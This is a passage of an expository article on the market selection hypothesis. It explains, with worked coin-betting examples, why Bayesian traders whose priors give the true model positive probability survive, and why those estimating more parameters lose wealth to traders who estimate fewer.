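# Which Bayesian learners survive competition: the true model in the prior and the size of the model space

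## How repeated betting turns accurate beliefs into wealth

The market selection hypothesis in economics is that competition moves wealth from people who make poor decisions to people who make good ones. In a financial market, those decisions depend on beliefs about uncertain events, so traders who assign accurate probabilities should end up with most of the wealth, and prices should come to reflect their beliefs.

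A trader who does not know the right probabilities may still be able to learn them. A Bayesian learner starts with several possible models of how events arise, assigns each a probability, and revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as events occur. Two Bayesians who start with different assumptions can learn at different speeds or reach different conclusions, and if they bet against each other, these differences affect how much wealth each ends up with. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) worked out who wins when traders can bet on every outcome separately. All else equal, wealth goes to Bayesians whose initial models include the true one and, among them, to those with fewer quantities to estimate. They also showed that this can fail when some bets are unavailable.

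### Where the idea came from

Economic theory in the mid-twentieth century assumed that firms maximise profit. Critics objected that managers have neither the information nor the tools to do it. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, replied that the reasoning inside a firm hardly matters, because only profitable firms stay in business, whatever their managers intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, with petrol stations along only one of them. An observer who knows where the petrol is can predict which road will still carry traffic.

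Alchian recognized that luck can produce long success, so such success proves little until one knows how many people started. He used the mathematician Borel's example of two million Parisians who pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

Milton Friedman drew a bolder conclusion in 1953. He argued that businesses that happen to behave as profit maximisers would prosper and expand, so economists may go on assuming maximisation even if no manager does the sums. Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that this goes further than Alchian's position, because competition can select only from the behaviour that is present. Alchian's survivors only have to beat the competitors they face, and someone wins a race even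 if every runner loafs. The economist Tjalling Koopmans raised a different objection in 1957. He wrote that if natural selection is the reason for believing in profit maximisation, economists should model the selection rather than assume its result.

Paul Cootner applied the argument to investors in 1964. He reasoned that a group that forecast stock prices better than average would accumulate wealth, so their forecasts would carry more weight in the market and the price would move closer to the true value. Blume and Easley began studying whether this happens in 1981. They recall in a later survey, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), that they coined the phrase "market selection hypothesis" for this question.

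The same survey shows why the question has to be about accuracy and not rationality. Economists often call a trader rational if her choices are consistent with maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities. But any rule for forecasting the next event from past ones, however inaccurate, matches the forecasts of a Bayesian with some initial beliefs, so a trader can be rational in this sense even if all her beliefs are wrong.

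### The market, step by step

In each round of betting, exactly one of several states occurs. If the bets are on a coin, the states are heads and tails. A model, or hypothesis, assigns a probability to every possible sequence of states, and the true model gives the probabilities with which the sequences actually occur. The coin example uses the simplest kind of true model, a fixed chance of heads in every round, independent of earlier rounds.

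Before each round the traders can buy two securities. One pays one unit of money if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and the other does the reverse. Economists call these Arrow securities. A market is complete if traders can bet on every state separately. Real markets seldom list Arrow securities, but traders can often build them from other securities. Suppose a bond pays one unit whatever happens and a share pays one unit only on tails. Someone who buys the bond and sells the share short gets the same payoffs as the heads security.

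Each trader has logarithmic utility, meaning that she values wealth by its logarithm. A doubling is then worth the same to her whether she starts with ten units or a thousand, and losing everything is infinitely bad. Suppose she believes that heads has probability $p$, and the heads security costs $\pi$. If she puts a fraction $a$ of her wealth on heads and the rest on tails, heads multiplies her wealth by $a/\pi$ and tails multiplies it by $(1-a)/(1-\pi)$. She therefore chooses $a$ to maximise

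$$p\log\frac{a}{\pi}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-a}{1-\pi}.$$

The price only adds a constant to this expression, so it doesn't affect the choice of $a$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $p/a=(1-p)/(1-a)$, so $a=p$. A trader who thinks heads has a 70% chance puts 70% of her wealth on heads and 30% on tails. This is the Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956 for repeated betting at fixed odds.

The trader splits her money between the two securities without regard to the price, but her net bet depends on it. One heads security and one tails security together pay one unit for certain, so matching amounts of the two are equivalent to cash, and she is betting only the excess of one over the other. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) expresses the rule as a net bet, in which a trader whose belief $p$ exceeds the price $\pi$ stakes a fraction $(p-\pi)/(1-\pi)$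 of her wealth on heads and keeps the rest. With a belief of 70% and a price of 0.65, she stakes one seventh of her wealth. Heads then leaves her 7.7% richer and tails 14.3% poorer, exactly as if she had split all her money 70 to 30. If the price equals her belief, she makes no net bet.

The price comes from adding up everybody's bets. Measure wealth in shares, so that all the traders together hold one unit, and let $r_i$ be the share of trader $i$. The traders stake $\sum_i p_i r_i$ in total on heads. Whichever state occurs, its security has to pay out all the money staked in the round, which is one unit, so there is one unit of the heads security to buy and its price is

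$$\pi=\sum_i p_i r_i .$$

The price is the average belief, with each trader's belief weighted by her wealth. (In Blume and Easley's own version each trader also consumes a fixed fraction of her wealth every round. If everyone is equally patient the fraction is the same for all, and it drops out of any comparison between them.)

This average may be wrong at first, because the initial distribution of wealth is arbitrary. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes a model by Bouchaud and Farmer in which the error persists. Agents never stop disagreeing, so they keep trading, and successful bold bets make a few of them extremely rich for a time. The price then follows the beliefs of those few instead of the unweighted average belief or the true probability. The problem is less severe when the bets are on a coin with a fixed bias. Luck still shifts wealth from round to round, but over many rounds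 the accuracy of beliefs has a larger effect.

### The wealth ratio of two traders

Suppose a market has two traders, Ana and Ben, who each start with half the wealth. Ana believes the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and Ben believes 60%. The price of the heads security is 0.65. If the coin lands heads, the rule above multiplies Ana's wealth by 0.70/0.65 and Ben's by 0.60/0.65, which leaves them with 53.8% and 46.2% of the total. If it lands tails, the multipliers are 0.30/0.35 and 0.40/0.35, so Ana drops to 42.9% and Ben rises to 57.1%.

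Divide Ana's new wealth by Ben's and the price cancels. Heads multiplies the ratio of their wealth by 7/6 and tails multiplies it by 3/4. The cancellation works for any pair of traders, any number of states and any crowd of other people in the market. Write $p_A(s)$ for the probability that Ana gave to the state $s$ that occurred, and $p_B(s)$ for Ben's. Then each round multiplies their wealth ratio by $p_A(s)/p_B(s)$, and over $T$ rounds

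$$\frac{r_A(T)}{r_B(T)}=\frac{r_A(0)}{r_B(0)}\times\frac{P_A(s_1,\dots,s_T)}{P_B(s_1,\dots,s_T)},$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the probabilities that each of them gave, before the first round, to the whole sequence that then came up.

The identity also holds when beliefs change. If a trader updates her beliefs after every toss, the probability she gave to the whole sequence is the probability she gave to the first state, times the probability she gave to the second given the first, and so on. Two learners can therefore be compared by the probabilities they gave to the sequence, without tracking the price or the other traders.

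If seven of ten tosses land heads, Ana ends up with $(7/6)^7(3/4)^3\approx 1.24$ times Ben's wealth. If six do, she ends up with only 0.80 times his, so a single toss can change who is ahead after ten.

### Wealth shares as a posterior

Now suppose an observer with no money in the market considers just two models of the coin, 70% heads and 60% heads, and gives each a probability of one half. Those starting probabilities are her prior. When the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule tells her to multiply the probability of each model by the chance that the model gave to heads, then divide by the total so that the results sum to one:

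$$\frac{0.5\times0.7}{0.5\times0.7+0.5\times0.6}\approx0.538 .$$

This revised probability is her posterior for the 70% model. It exactly equals Ana's wealth share after the same toss, and the two remain equal after every later toss. In the wealth calculation, a trader's wealth share replaces the observer's probability for a model, and the price, 0.65, is the sum in the denominator. The price is also the probability the observer would have given to heads before the toss. *Kelly Bettors* derives this correspondence for a yes-or-no event with any number of traders, and Blume and Easley summarise it by saying that the market is a Bayesian learner. The correspondence doesn't require any trader to learn. Even if Ana and Ben never change their beliefs, the price moves from 0.650 to 0.654 after a head, as the observer's forecast would.

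The correspondence also applies to a trader who learns. Suppose Cleo joins the market with the observer's prior, half on each model, and bets her current forecast in every round. Her wealth will always equal what she would have if she had given half her money to a manager with Ana's belief and half to one with Ben's, and never moved money between them. As one manager does better, that manager holds a larger share of her fund, and the two shares always equal her posterior probabilities. Her total wealth is therefore the average of what she would have had by betting on each model alone, weighted by her prior.

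A prior's support is the set of models it does not rule out. Cleo's support contains two models, so her prior is finite. If the coin really lands heads 65% of the time, her support leaves out the true model, so she is misspecified, even though the truth lies midway between the two values she considers. Another learner might have a continuous prior, which spreads a density over every bias between 0 and 1. The true bias is then in the support, but any single bias, including the true one, has probability zero. The dimension of a continuous prior is the number of free parameters to estimate, which is one for a coin and five for a six-sided die.

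### How fast accuracy pays

Over a long run the share of heads settles near its true probability, by the law of large numbers, and the identity then gives the speed at which one trader pulls away from another. Let $q_s$ be the true probability of state $s$. The relative entropy of a belief $p$ is

$$I_q(p)=\sum_s q_s\log\frac{q_s}{p_s},$$

the average log-wealth per round that a trader loses by betting on $p$ instead of on the truth. It is also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero if $p=q$ and positive otherwise. The log of the wealth ratio between Ana and Ben grows on average by $I_q(p_B)-I_q(p_A)$ per round, so the trader with the smaller relative entropy gains.

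Suppose Ana is right and the coin does land heads 70% of the time. Her relative entropy is zero and Ben's, with natural logarithms, is

$$0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.6}+0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.4}\approx0.1079-0.0863=0.0216 .$$

Ben thus loses about 2% of his wealth relative to Ana's in a typical round. Over 1,000 rounds, his log-wealth falls by an average of 21.6 relative to hers. Since $e^{21.6}$ is about 2.4 billion, a fall of that size leaves him with less than a billionth of the total wealth.

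Luck matters a good deal before then. Ana is ahead whenever more than 65.1% of the tosses so far have been heads, the share at which the two log-probabilities are equal.

| Rounds | Ana's average lead in log-wealth | Standard deviation of the lead | Chance that Ben is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 35% |
| 100 | 2.16 | 2.02 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 21.6 | 6.4 | about 0.05% |

The average lead grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the spread around it grows only with the square root of that number. So a hundred rounds would be a poor test of which bettor knows the coin's probability of heads, but a thousand would be a good one.

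These results concern the growth of wealth, which is different from expected return. Imagine a trader who agrees with Ana about the coin but puts everything on heads each round, while the price stays at 0.65. His expected return is 7.7% a round and Ana's is about 1.1%, but he goes bankrupt at the first tail, and his chance of lasting twenty rounds is below one in a thousand. Blume and Easley use this distinction to respond to work from around 1990, which found that traders with mistaken beliefs can earn higher expected returns by taking more risk. They reply that the finding may well be right, but that long-run survival depends on the expected logarithm of the return. The risk of bankruptcy is also why the models need every trader to give every possible state some probability. A trader who gives a state zero probability bets nothing on it, so if it occurs he loses all his wealth and has nothing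 left to bet.

Logarithmic utility simplifies the algebra, but the result does not depend on it. In complete markets whose total resources stay within fixed bounds, survival depends on traders' beliefs and patience, not on their attitudes to risk. Blume and Easley's 2007 article gives the intuition. Ana is certain that a coin's share of heads will approach 70% in the long run, and Ben is certain that it will approach 60%. Each thinks the sequences the other expects are practically impossible, so each will sell claims on them for almost nothing. Only one kind of sequence occurs, and whoever bought the claims on it ends up with all the wealth.

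### Surviving, vanishing and regret

Economists say that Ben vanishes, because his share of the wealth tends to zero. Survival is harder to define, because a share that doesn't tend to zero may still never settle. In the 2008 survey, Blume and Easley define both terms by consumption, which for these traders is a fixed fraction of wealth. A trader vanishes if her consumption tends to zero, and survives if it keeps returning above some positive level, however long the gaps between returns (its lim sup is positive). A stricter definition, which suits comparisons between learning algorithms, counts a trader as surviving only if her share eventually stays above some positive constant with probability one (its lim inf is positive).

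The two definitions differ when traders are equally wrong. If a coin is fair and one trader believes the chance of heads is 40% while the other believes it is 60%, their relative entropies are equal and neither has an advantage. Each head multiplies the ratio of the second trader's wealth to the first's by 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5. The log of this ratio is a random walk with no drift, so it repeatedly wanders arbitrarily far in both directions. Each trader's share of the wealth therefore comes arbitrarily close to both one and zero infinitely often. Both traders survive on Blume and Easley's definition, but neither survives on the stricter one, although neither vanishes.

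Computer scientists who study learning usually measure performance by regret instead. A learner's regret after $T$ rounds is the log-wealth by which she trails the best fixed bet chosen in hindsight. For a coin, that bet puts a fraction of wealth on heads equal to the share of heads that came up. If 1,000 tosses of the 70% coin bring 720 heads, the best fixed bet is 72% on heads. Ana's regret is then 0.97 and Ben's is 31.4. Ana has some regret even though she knew the true probability, because the best bet in hindsight matches the share of heads in this particular sequence, which differs from 70% by chance.

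Both traders' regrets are measured against the same hindsight bet, so it cancels when one regret is subtracted from the other. Apart from any difference in starting wealth, the log of the ratio of Ana's wealth to Ben's is therefore Ben's regret minus Ana's, which is 31.4 − 0.97, or about 30.4. This relationship holds after any number of rounds and for any sequence of states, random or not.

That makes it possible to compare Bayesians with no-regret learners, which have no prior and follow a method whose regret per round tends to zero on any sequence of states. The wealth ratio depends on total regret, so low regret per round does not guarantee success. A trader whose total regret grows without limit, even as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds, loses her whole share in the end to a competitor whose total regret stays bounded.

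## A short list of hypotheses that includes the truth

A Bayesian's total regret stays bounded, on average, if her prior gives the true model a positive probability, however small. Suppose Cleo divides her prior equally between a 70% coin and a 60% coin, and bets against Ana, who knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time. As long as Cleo gives the 60% model appreciable probability, she tends to lose money to Ana, but the total she can lose is limited.

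### The survival bound

In effect, Cleo has given half her money to a manager who bets as Ana does and half to one who bets as Ben does. If Cleo and Ana start equally rich, the first manager's fund is always worth half of Ana's wealth. Since the second fund is also worth something, Cleo always has more than half as much as Ana, and therefore more than a third of their combined wealth.

The general proof takes two lines. Let $\lambda_k$ be the prior probability of model $k$, let $\lambda_*$ be the prior probability of the true model, and write $P_B$ for the Bayesian's probabilities and $P_*$ for the true ones. Then

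$$P_B(s_1,\dots,s_T)=\sum_k \lambda_k P_k(s_1,\dots,s_T)\;\ge\;\lambda_* P_*(s_1,\dots,s_T),$$

$$\log\frac{P_*(s_1,\dots,s_T)}{P_B(s_1,\dots,s_T)}\;\le\;\log\frac{1}{\lambda_*}.$$

The left side of the second line is how far the Bayesian's log-wealth trails that of an informed trader who started equally rich. The bound holds for every sequence of states and any number of rounds. For Cleo it is log 2, or about 0.69. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) prove survival by bounding this gap in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*.

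Easley and colleagues show that with $S$ possible states, the informed trader's expected regret approaches $(S-1)/2$, which is 0.5 for a coin and 2.5 for a die. Cleo's expected regret therefore stays below about 1.2 no matter how long the betting lasts.

### How false hypotheses lose their weight

The odds of a false model against the true one change just as Ben's wealth changes relative to Ana's. Their logarithm falls on average by the relative entropy each round, so the odds shrink exponentially. For the 60% model the average fall is 0.0216 per round, and the odds halve about every 32 rounds. If 70 of the first 100 tosses land heads, Cleo still gives the 60% model a probability of 10%. After 1,000 tosses with 700 heads, she gives it a probability of less than one in a billion, and her bets are practically the same as Ana's.

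Bayes' rule also gives the exact size of the gap between them. Cleo's posterior for the true model is $\lambda_*P_*/P_B$, so

$$\frac{\text{Cleo's wealth}}{\text{Ana's wealth}}=\frac{P_B}{P_*}=\frac{\text{prior probability of the true model}}{\text{posterior probability of the true model}}.$$

At the start, Cleo's prior and posterior for the truth are equal, so she and Ana are equally rich. If early luck favours the 60% model and Cleo's posterior for the truth drops to 40%, she is briefly 1.25 times as rich as Ana. As the posterior rises towards one, the ratio of Cleo's wealth to Ana's approaches her prior of one half, so Cleo ends up with a third of the wealth and Ana with two thirds.

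### Three hypotheses against four

Easley and colleagues simulated a contest between two Bayesians whose lists of hypotheses both include the truth. The coin again lands heads 70% of the time. One learner, here called Tom, considers three hypotheses: 80%, 70% and 60% heads. The other, Fay, considers the same three and also a fair coin. Each gives equal prior probability to every hypothesis on their list, and they start with equal wealth. Both survive, but Tom, who has the shorter list, ends up richer.

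The final shares follow from the priors. Write $P_{80}$, $P_{70}$, $P_{60}$ and $P_{50}$ for the probabilities that the four hypotheses gave to the tosses so far. Tom gave those tosses a probability of $\frac13(P_{80}+P_{70}+P_{60})$ and Fay gave them $\frac14(P_{80}+P_{70}+P_{60}+P_{50})$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\text{Tom's wealth}}{\text{Fay's wealth}}=\frac43\,(1-m),$$

where $m$ is Fay's current posterior for the fair coin. It starts at one quarter, which makes the ratio one, and tends to zero. The ratio therefore tends to 4/3, so Tom ends up with 4/7 of the wealth and Fay with 3/7.

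| Tosses, 70% of them heads | Fay's probability for the fair coin | Tom's share | Fay's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 14.6% | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 56.9% | 43.1% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 57.1% | 42.9% |

Fay's extra hypothesis helps her if the early tosses look fair by chance. She is ahead after ten tosses if six or fewer land heads, which happens 35% of the time. Her advantage disappears as the share of heads approaches 70%.

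The same reasoning applies to any finite number of traders. In the end, each one keeps only the money she gave at the start to the manager with the true model. Her final share is therefore proportional to her starting wealth times her prior probability for the truth. If Ana joined Tom and Fay with the same starting wealth, the three would end up with 12/19, 4/19 and 3/19 of the total. Ben would end up with nothing because he gave the truth no probability.

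A long list can leave a learner with little wealth, but only because she gives the truth a low prior probability. If she spreads her prior evenly over a thousand hypotheses, one of them true, and competes with an equally rich informed trader, she ends up with 1/1001 of the wealth. She still survives by either definition, and she could keep the whole list and do as well as Cleo by giving the true hypothesis half of her prior. The list can also be infinite. With prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a learner whose tenth hypothesis is true loses at most log 1,024, or 6.9. Ben loses that much, on average, in 321 rounds, and his losses continue to grow after that.

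### Positive probability and merging of opinions

The bound requires the true model to have positive prior probability, not just to be in the prior's support. With a continuous prior, such as one spread evenly over every bias from 0 to 1, the 70% coin is in the support but $\lambda_*$ is zero, so the bound is infinite.

Probability theorists call the condition she lacks absolute continuity. The true probabilities are absolutely continuous with respect to a trader's beliefs if every event she gives probability zero also has true probability zero. This includes events that nobody could observe in finite time, such as "the share of heads tends to exactly 70%". Cleo satisfies the condition because she gives any event at least half of its true probability. The learner with the evenly spread prior fails it because she gives that 70% event probability zero, although it is certain to happen.

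David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if the truth is absolutely continuous with respect to a learner's beliefs, her opinions merge with those of someone who knows the true probabilities. This means that, with probability one, the largest difference between the probabilities the two give to any event in the entire future tends to zero as the rounds go on. For Cleo and Ana, this difference after each round equals the probability that Cleo still gives to the 60% model. Ana and Ben are each certain of a different bias, so their opinions never merge and the difference stays at one.

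QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, proves the theorem using the ratio of the true probability of the past to the learner's probability of it. In a market, this ratio is the informed trader's wealth divided by the learner's. The remaining disagreement between the two traders equals half the further movement, up or down, that the learner expects in the ratio, as a fraction of its current value. Absolute continuity guarantees that the ratio settles at a finite level, and once it has nearly settled, the traders have little left to bet on.

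For independent draws such as coin tosses, a Bayesian who considers fixed biases satisfies absolute continuity only if she gives the exact true bias positive probability. A trader who uses some other rule can also satisfy it if her errors shrink fast enough. A small forecast error $e$ produces a loss of roughly a constant times $e^2$. If the error in round $t$ is proportional to $1/t$, the total loss is finite, but if it is proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, the total grows without limit, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. QuantEcon gives the same dividing line for normal distributions, using a theorem Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948.

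Merging with another learner is easier than merging with the truth. QuantEcon simulates two learners who consider every possible bias of a coin. One begins by expecting heads 11% of the time and the other 89%. With a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, the largest difference between their probabilities fell from 0.99 to 0.23 over 600 tosses, and it tends to zero as the tosses continue. But each learner always gives probability zero to a bias of exactly 65%.

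### A grain of truth

Game theorists met the same condition when they asked whether players can learn to predict each other. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who repeat a game forever, each starting with beliefs about the others' strategies. Suppose there are two players, and each gives positive probability to the strategy the other has actually chosen, which Kalai and Lehrer call a grain of truth. Both players then learn to predict the future of the game accurately, and they end up in a Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

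Players can converge to a Nash equilibrium without a grain of truth. Sandroni (2000), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, gives an example in which two players want to coordinate. Each gets 2 if one plays top and the other left, each gets 1 if they play bottom and right, and otherwise both get nothing. In a simple version, the first player thinks that her partner plays left with some fixed chance, and she considers all values of that chance equally likely. She therefore starts by expecting left with probability one half, and she plays top because it is the better choice whenever that probability exceeds one third. Her partner reasons in the same way and plays left, and after every round each is surer of the other. They play top and left forever, which is a Nash equilibrium, although each initially gave probability zero to the other doing so.

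In a betting market the same beliefs would ruin her. Her forecast for round $t$ is $t/(t+1)$, so the probability she gave to $T$ rounds of left in a row is

$$\frac12\times\frac23\times\cdots\times\frac{T}{T+1}=\frac{1}{T+1}.$$

After 999 rounds she expects left with probability 99.9%. But if she had been betting on these forecasts against a trader who started with the same wealth and knew that her partner would always play left, she would have a thousandth of that trader's wealth. In the game she only has to be sure enough to choose top, but in the market any remaining doubt costs her money, and her doubts shrink too slowly to keep her wealth from falling toward zero relative to the trader's.

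Sandroni also observes that a player could give the exact truth a tiny extra probability without much changing her forecasts. If she were betting, a prior probability of 1% on "always left" would keep her wealth from ever falling below a hundredth of the informed trader's. Two traders can therefore make almost identical forecasts in nearly every round even though only one of them survives.

### Who survives beside correct expectations

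These results assume that everyone saves the same fraction of wealth. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that with equal savings rates, traders who maximise expected log-wealth end up with everything, but that if nobody does so, accurate forecasters may lose to inaccurate ones. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save in a Lucas tree economy, where assets yield uncertain amounts of output, as trees yield fruit. He found that among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately prosper most and drive the others out. Blume and Easley describe his result as showing that, apart from differences in patience, if some traders have correct expectations, all survivors do. In 2006 they extended it to all complete markets whose total resources stay within fixed bounds.

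Tom and Fay show that a survivor can start with incorrect expectations. But she has to acquire correct ones quickly, and Sandroni's measure of accuracy can miss how quickly she does so because it averages over rounds. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, points out that an average is too coarse to detect losses that grow only as fast as the logarithm of time. The player in the coordination game, for example, trails by 6.9 in log-wealth after 999 rounds, which is only 0.007 per round. This average tends to zero, but so does her share of the wealth. Massari adds that Blume and Easley's measure can also give wrong answers about such small differences, and refers to his earlier note on their paper, Massari (2013), *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*. The bound for finite priors avoids this problem because it compares total log-wealth.

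### Do Bayesians beat other learners?

Blume and Easley claimed in 2006 that markets favour Bayesians with the truth in the support of their prior. In their 2008 survey, they describe this as a victory over "comparable non-Bayesians". The claim depends heavily on what counts as comparable. Someone who always bets 70% on heads and ignores all evidence is not learning, but if the coin happens to land heads 70% of the time, no Bayesian can drive her out.

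Easley and colleagues simulated a fairer contest, between a Bayesian with Tom's three hypotheses and a learner that applied a method called UCB (upper confidence bound) to the same three. UCB bets on one hypothesis at a time, scoring each by its past results plus a bonus that is larger for hypotheses it has seldom used. Because of the bonus, it never stops returning to the false hypotheses, though it does so less and less often, and its total loss grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The Bayesian drove it out of the market. When two UCB learners replaced Tom and Fay in the three-against-four contest, the one with the shorter list gained an early lead. Such a lead is permanent between Bayesians, but here later random swings erased it.

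UCB is a weak opponent here, though, because it learns only from the hypothesis it has just used, while every toss reveals how all three would have done. A stronger opponent is a learner who has no prior, never calculates a posterior, and always bets on whichever hypothesis has fitted the tosses best so far. With probability one, he switches hypotheses only a finite number of times and then bets on the truth forever, so his total loss is finite and he survives alongside Tom. Easley and colleagues report a more careful form of the claim from the economics literature, that markets select against every procedure that does not eventually behave like Bayesian learning. This is correct for a finite list in the sense that if a rule survives against the Bayesian whichever hypothesis on the list is true, then each hypothesis is absolutely continuous with respect to the rule's forecasts, and those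 forecasts merge with the truth in every case.

One objection to the whole comparison is that the learner who follows the best-fitting hypothesis is also a Bayesian, only with a different prior, because any forecasting rule matches the forecasts of some Bayesian. Blume and Easley prove the match using a standard theorem of Kolmogorov's, by which any learner's successive forecasts combine into a single belief about infinite sequences. For example, a gambler who thinks that results tend to alternate might expect heads with probability 30% after a head and 70% after a tail. He is a Bayesian who is certain of a bad model, and on the 70% coin his wealth falls by about 21% relative to Ana's in a typical round. Blume and Easley conclude that a record of a trader's forecasts cannot rule out that she is a Bayesian unless the observer already knows something about her prior.

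The claim that markets select for Bayesians rules nothing out unless the prior is restricted. The restriction that matters for survival beside an informed trader is absolute continuity, which depends on a trader's forecasts, not on the reasoning behind them. Blume and Easley argue that traders cannot get a prior that gives the truth positive probability from learning, because the prior is part of the description of how they learn. Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities by evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero however the coin lands.

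## Two learners who include the truth but estimate different numbers of parameters

A learner who spreads her prior evenly over every bias from 0 to 1 will eventually learn the true bias to any accuracy, but she will lose almost all her wealth to a trader who knew it from the start. The more parameters she has to estimate, the faster she loses it. This is why, in Blume and Easley's 2006 result, the market favors learners with smaller parameter spaces among those whose priors include the truth.

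### The price of one unknown probability

Una gives equal prior weight to every bias and bets against Ana, who knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time. After $k$ heads in $T$ tosses, Una expects heads next with probability $(k+1)/(T+2)$, a rule that goes back to Laplace. The probability she gave in advance to any particular sequence with $k$ heads is

$$\int_0^1\theta^k(1-\theta)^{T-k}\,d\theta=\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{k}} .$$

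If Ana and Una start with equal wealth and 70 of the first 100 tosses land heads, Ana is then 8.8 times as rich as Una. If 7,000 of the first 10,000 land heads, she is 87 times as rich. Cleo, whose two hypotheses included the 70% coin, would still have more than half of Ana's wealth in both cases.

Una's wealth is what she would have if she had divided her money evenly among a great many managers, one for each bias. After 100 tosses, nobody can tell a 70% coin from a 71% coin, so the manager who believes the bias is 71% has done about as well as Ana. Managers whose beliefs are far from 70% have lost nearly everything. As the tosses accumulate, the range of biases whose managers have kept up with Ana narrows in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. After 100 tosses, Una has what she would have if she had given 11% of her money to a manager with Ana's belief and thrown the rest away. After 10,000 tosses,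 the figure is just over 1%.

We can also add up this loss round by round. Una's errors shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$, too slowly for her total loss to stay finite. For a coin of any bias, she loses an average of about $1/(2t)$ in log-wealth in round $t$, which is 0.5% in round 100 and 0.005% in round 10,000. Over $T$ rounds, these losses add up to about $\tfrac12\log T$.

### Any number of parameters

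The calculation extends to a learner with $d$ parameters, under conditions that Blume and Easley set out in their survey. The draws are independent, with fixed probabilities. The learner's parameters range over a bounded region of $d$-dimensional space with the true values $\theta_*$ inside it. The probability of the data varies smoothly with the parameters. Her prior is a density $w$, taken here to be continuous and positive at the truth. Blume and Easley also assume that everyone is equally patient, so that the comparison between learners depends only on their beliefs.

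The probability the learner gave to the observed sequence is an average over all parameter values,

$$P_B=\int w(\theta)\,P_\theta(s_1,\dots,s_T)\,d\theta .$$

After many rounds, $P_\theta$ has a sharp peak at the values $\hat\theta$ that fit the data best. Because the draws are independent, $\log P_\theta$ is a sum of $T$ similar terms, so its curvature at the peak grows in proportion to $T$. Statisticians call the average curvature per round the Fisher information, written here as a matrix $J$. For a coin it is the single number $1/(q(1-q))$, where $q$ is the chance of heads. Near the peak,

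$$P_\theta\approx P_{\hat\theta}\,\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{T}{2}\,(\theta-\hat\theta)^{\top}J\,(\theta-\hat\theta)\right).$$

This is the shape of a normal distribution. The prior density hardly changes across so narrow a peak, so it comes out of the integral as a constant, and the standard formula for the volume under a normal curve gives

$$P_B\approx P_{\hat\theta}\;w(\hat\theta)\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}\right)^{d/2}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\det J}} .$$

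The last step replaces the best-fitting parameters by the true ones. The best fit always beats the truth slightly in hindsight, by an amount in log-probability that behaves like half the sum of $d$ squared standard normal variables, written $\chi^2_d$. The informed trader's lead over the learner in log-wealth, if they started equal, is therefore

$$\log\frac{P_*}{P_B}\approx\frac d2\log\frac{T}{2\pi}+\frac12\log\det J(\theta_*)-\log w(\theta_*)-\frac12\chi^2_d .$$

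Only the first term grows. Clarke and Barron (1990) showed in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods* that the expected gap is $\frac d2\log T$ plus a constant. Blume and Easley's survey prints the random term as $\chi^2_d$ without the factor of minus one half, but this doesn't change which learner vanishes.

Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, explain the first term using volume. Each parameter can usually be estimated to within about $1/\sqrt T$, so the models that the learner cannot yet distinguish from the truth fill a small cube of volume $T^{-d/2}$. She keeps roughly the money she gave to the managers inside that cube.

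If two Bayesians meet these conditions but estimate different numbers of parameters, $d_1<d_2$, both fall behind the informed trader, the second faster than the first. The ratio of the first learner's wealth to the second's grows like $T^{(d_2-d_1)/2}$, so the second learner's share of wealth goes to zero even though her forecasts converge to the truth. Her share shrinks polynomially in the number of rounds, whereas Ben, who was certain of the wrong bias, lost his wealth exponentially.

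A better prior can only postpone the learner's decline relative to the informed trader. If her prior density at the truth were ten times as high, she would be ten times as rich at any late date, but her relative wealth would still shrink at the same rate. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice, makes the density proportional to $\sqrt{\det J}$, so the two constant terms have the same sum wherever the truth lies.

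Lattimore and Hutter obtain an upper bound of the same form on the loss when the draws depend on one another. A learner who lets the chance of heads depend on the previous toss estimates two biases, one for tosses that follow a head and one for tosses that follow a tail, so her bound grows as $\log T$ instead of $\frac12\log T$. For a six-sided die, letting the chances depend on the previous roll raises the number of parameters from 5 to 30.

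### Three states, with one parameter or two

A contest with three states is simple enough to work out exactly. The true probabilities of the states are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Una assumes, correctly, that the second and third states are equally likely, so she estimates only the probability of the first state. Her competitor Dov doesn't assume this and estimates two parameters. At the start, Una considers every value of her parameter equally likely, Dov considers every set of three probabilities equally likely, and they have equal wealth.

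Suppose that after $T$ rounds the three states have occurred $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ times, and let $m=n_2+n_3$. The probabilities the two learners gave to the sequence are

$$P_U=\frac{1}{2^m}\cdot\frac{n_1!\,m!}{(T+1)!},\qquad P_D=\frac{2\,n_1!\,n_2!\,n_3!}{(T+2)!},$$

and dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\text{Una's wealth}}{\text{Dov's wealth}}=\frac{T+2}{2}\times\frac{\binom{m}{n_2}}{2^m}.$$

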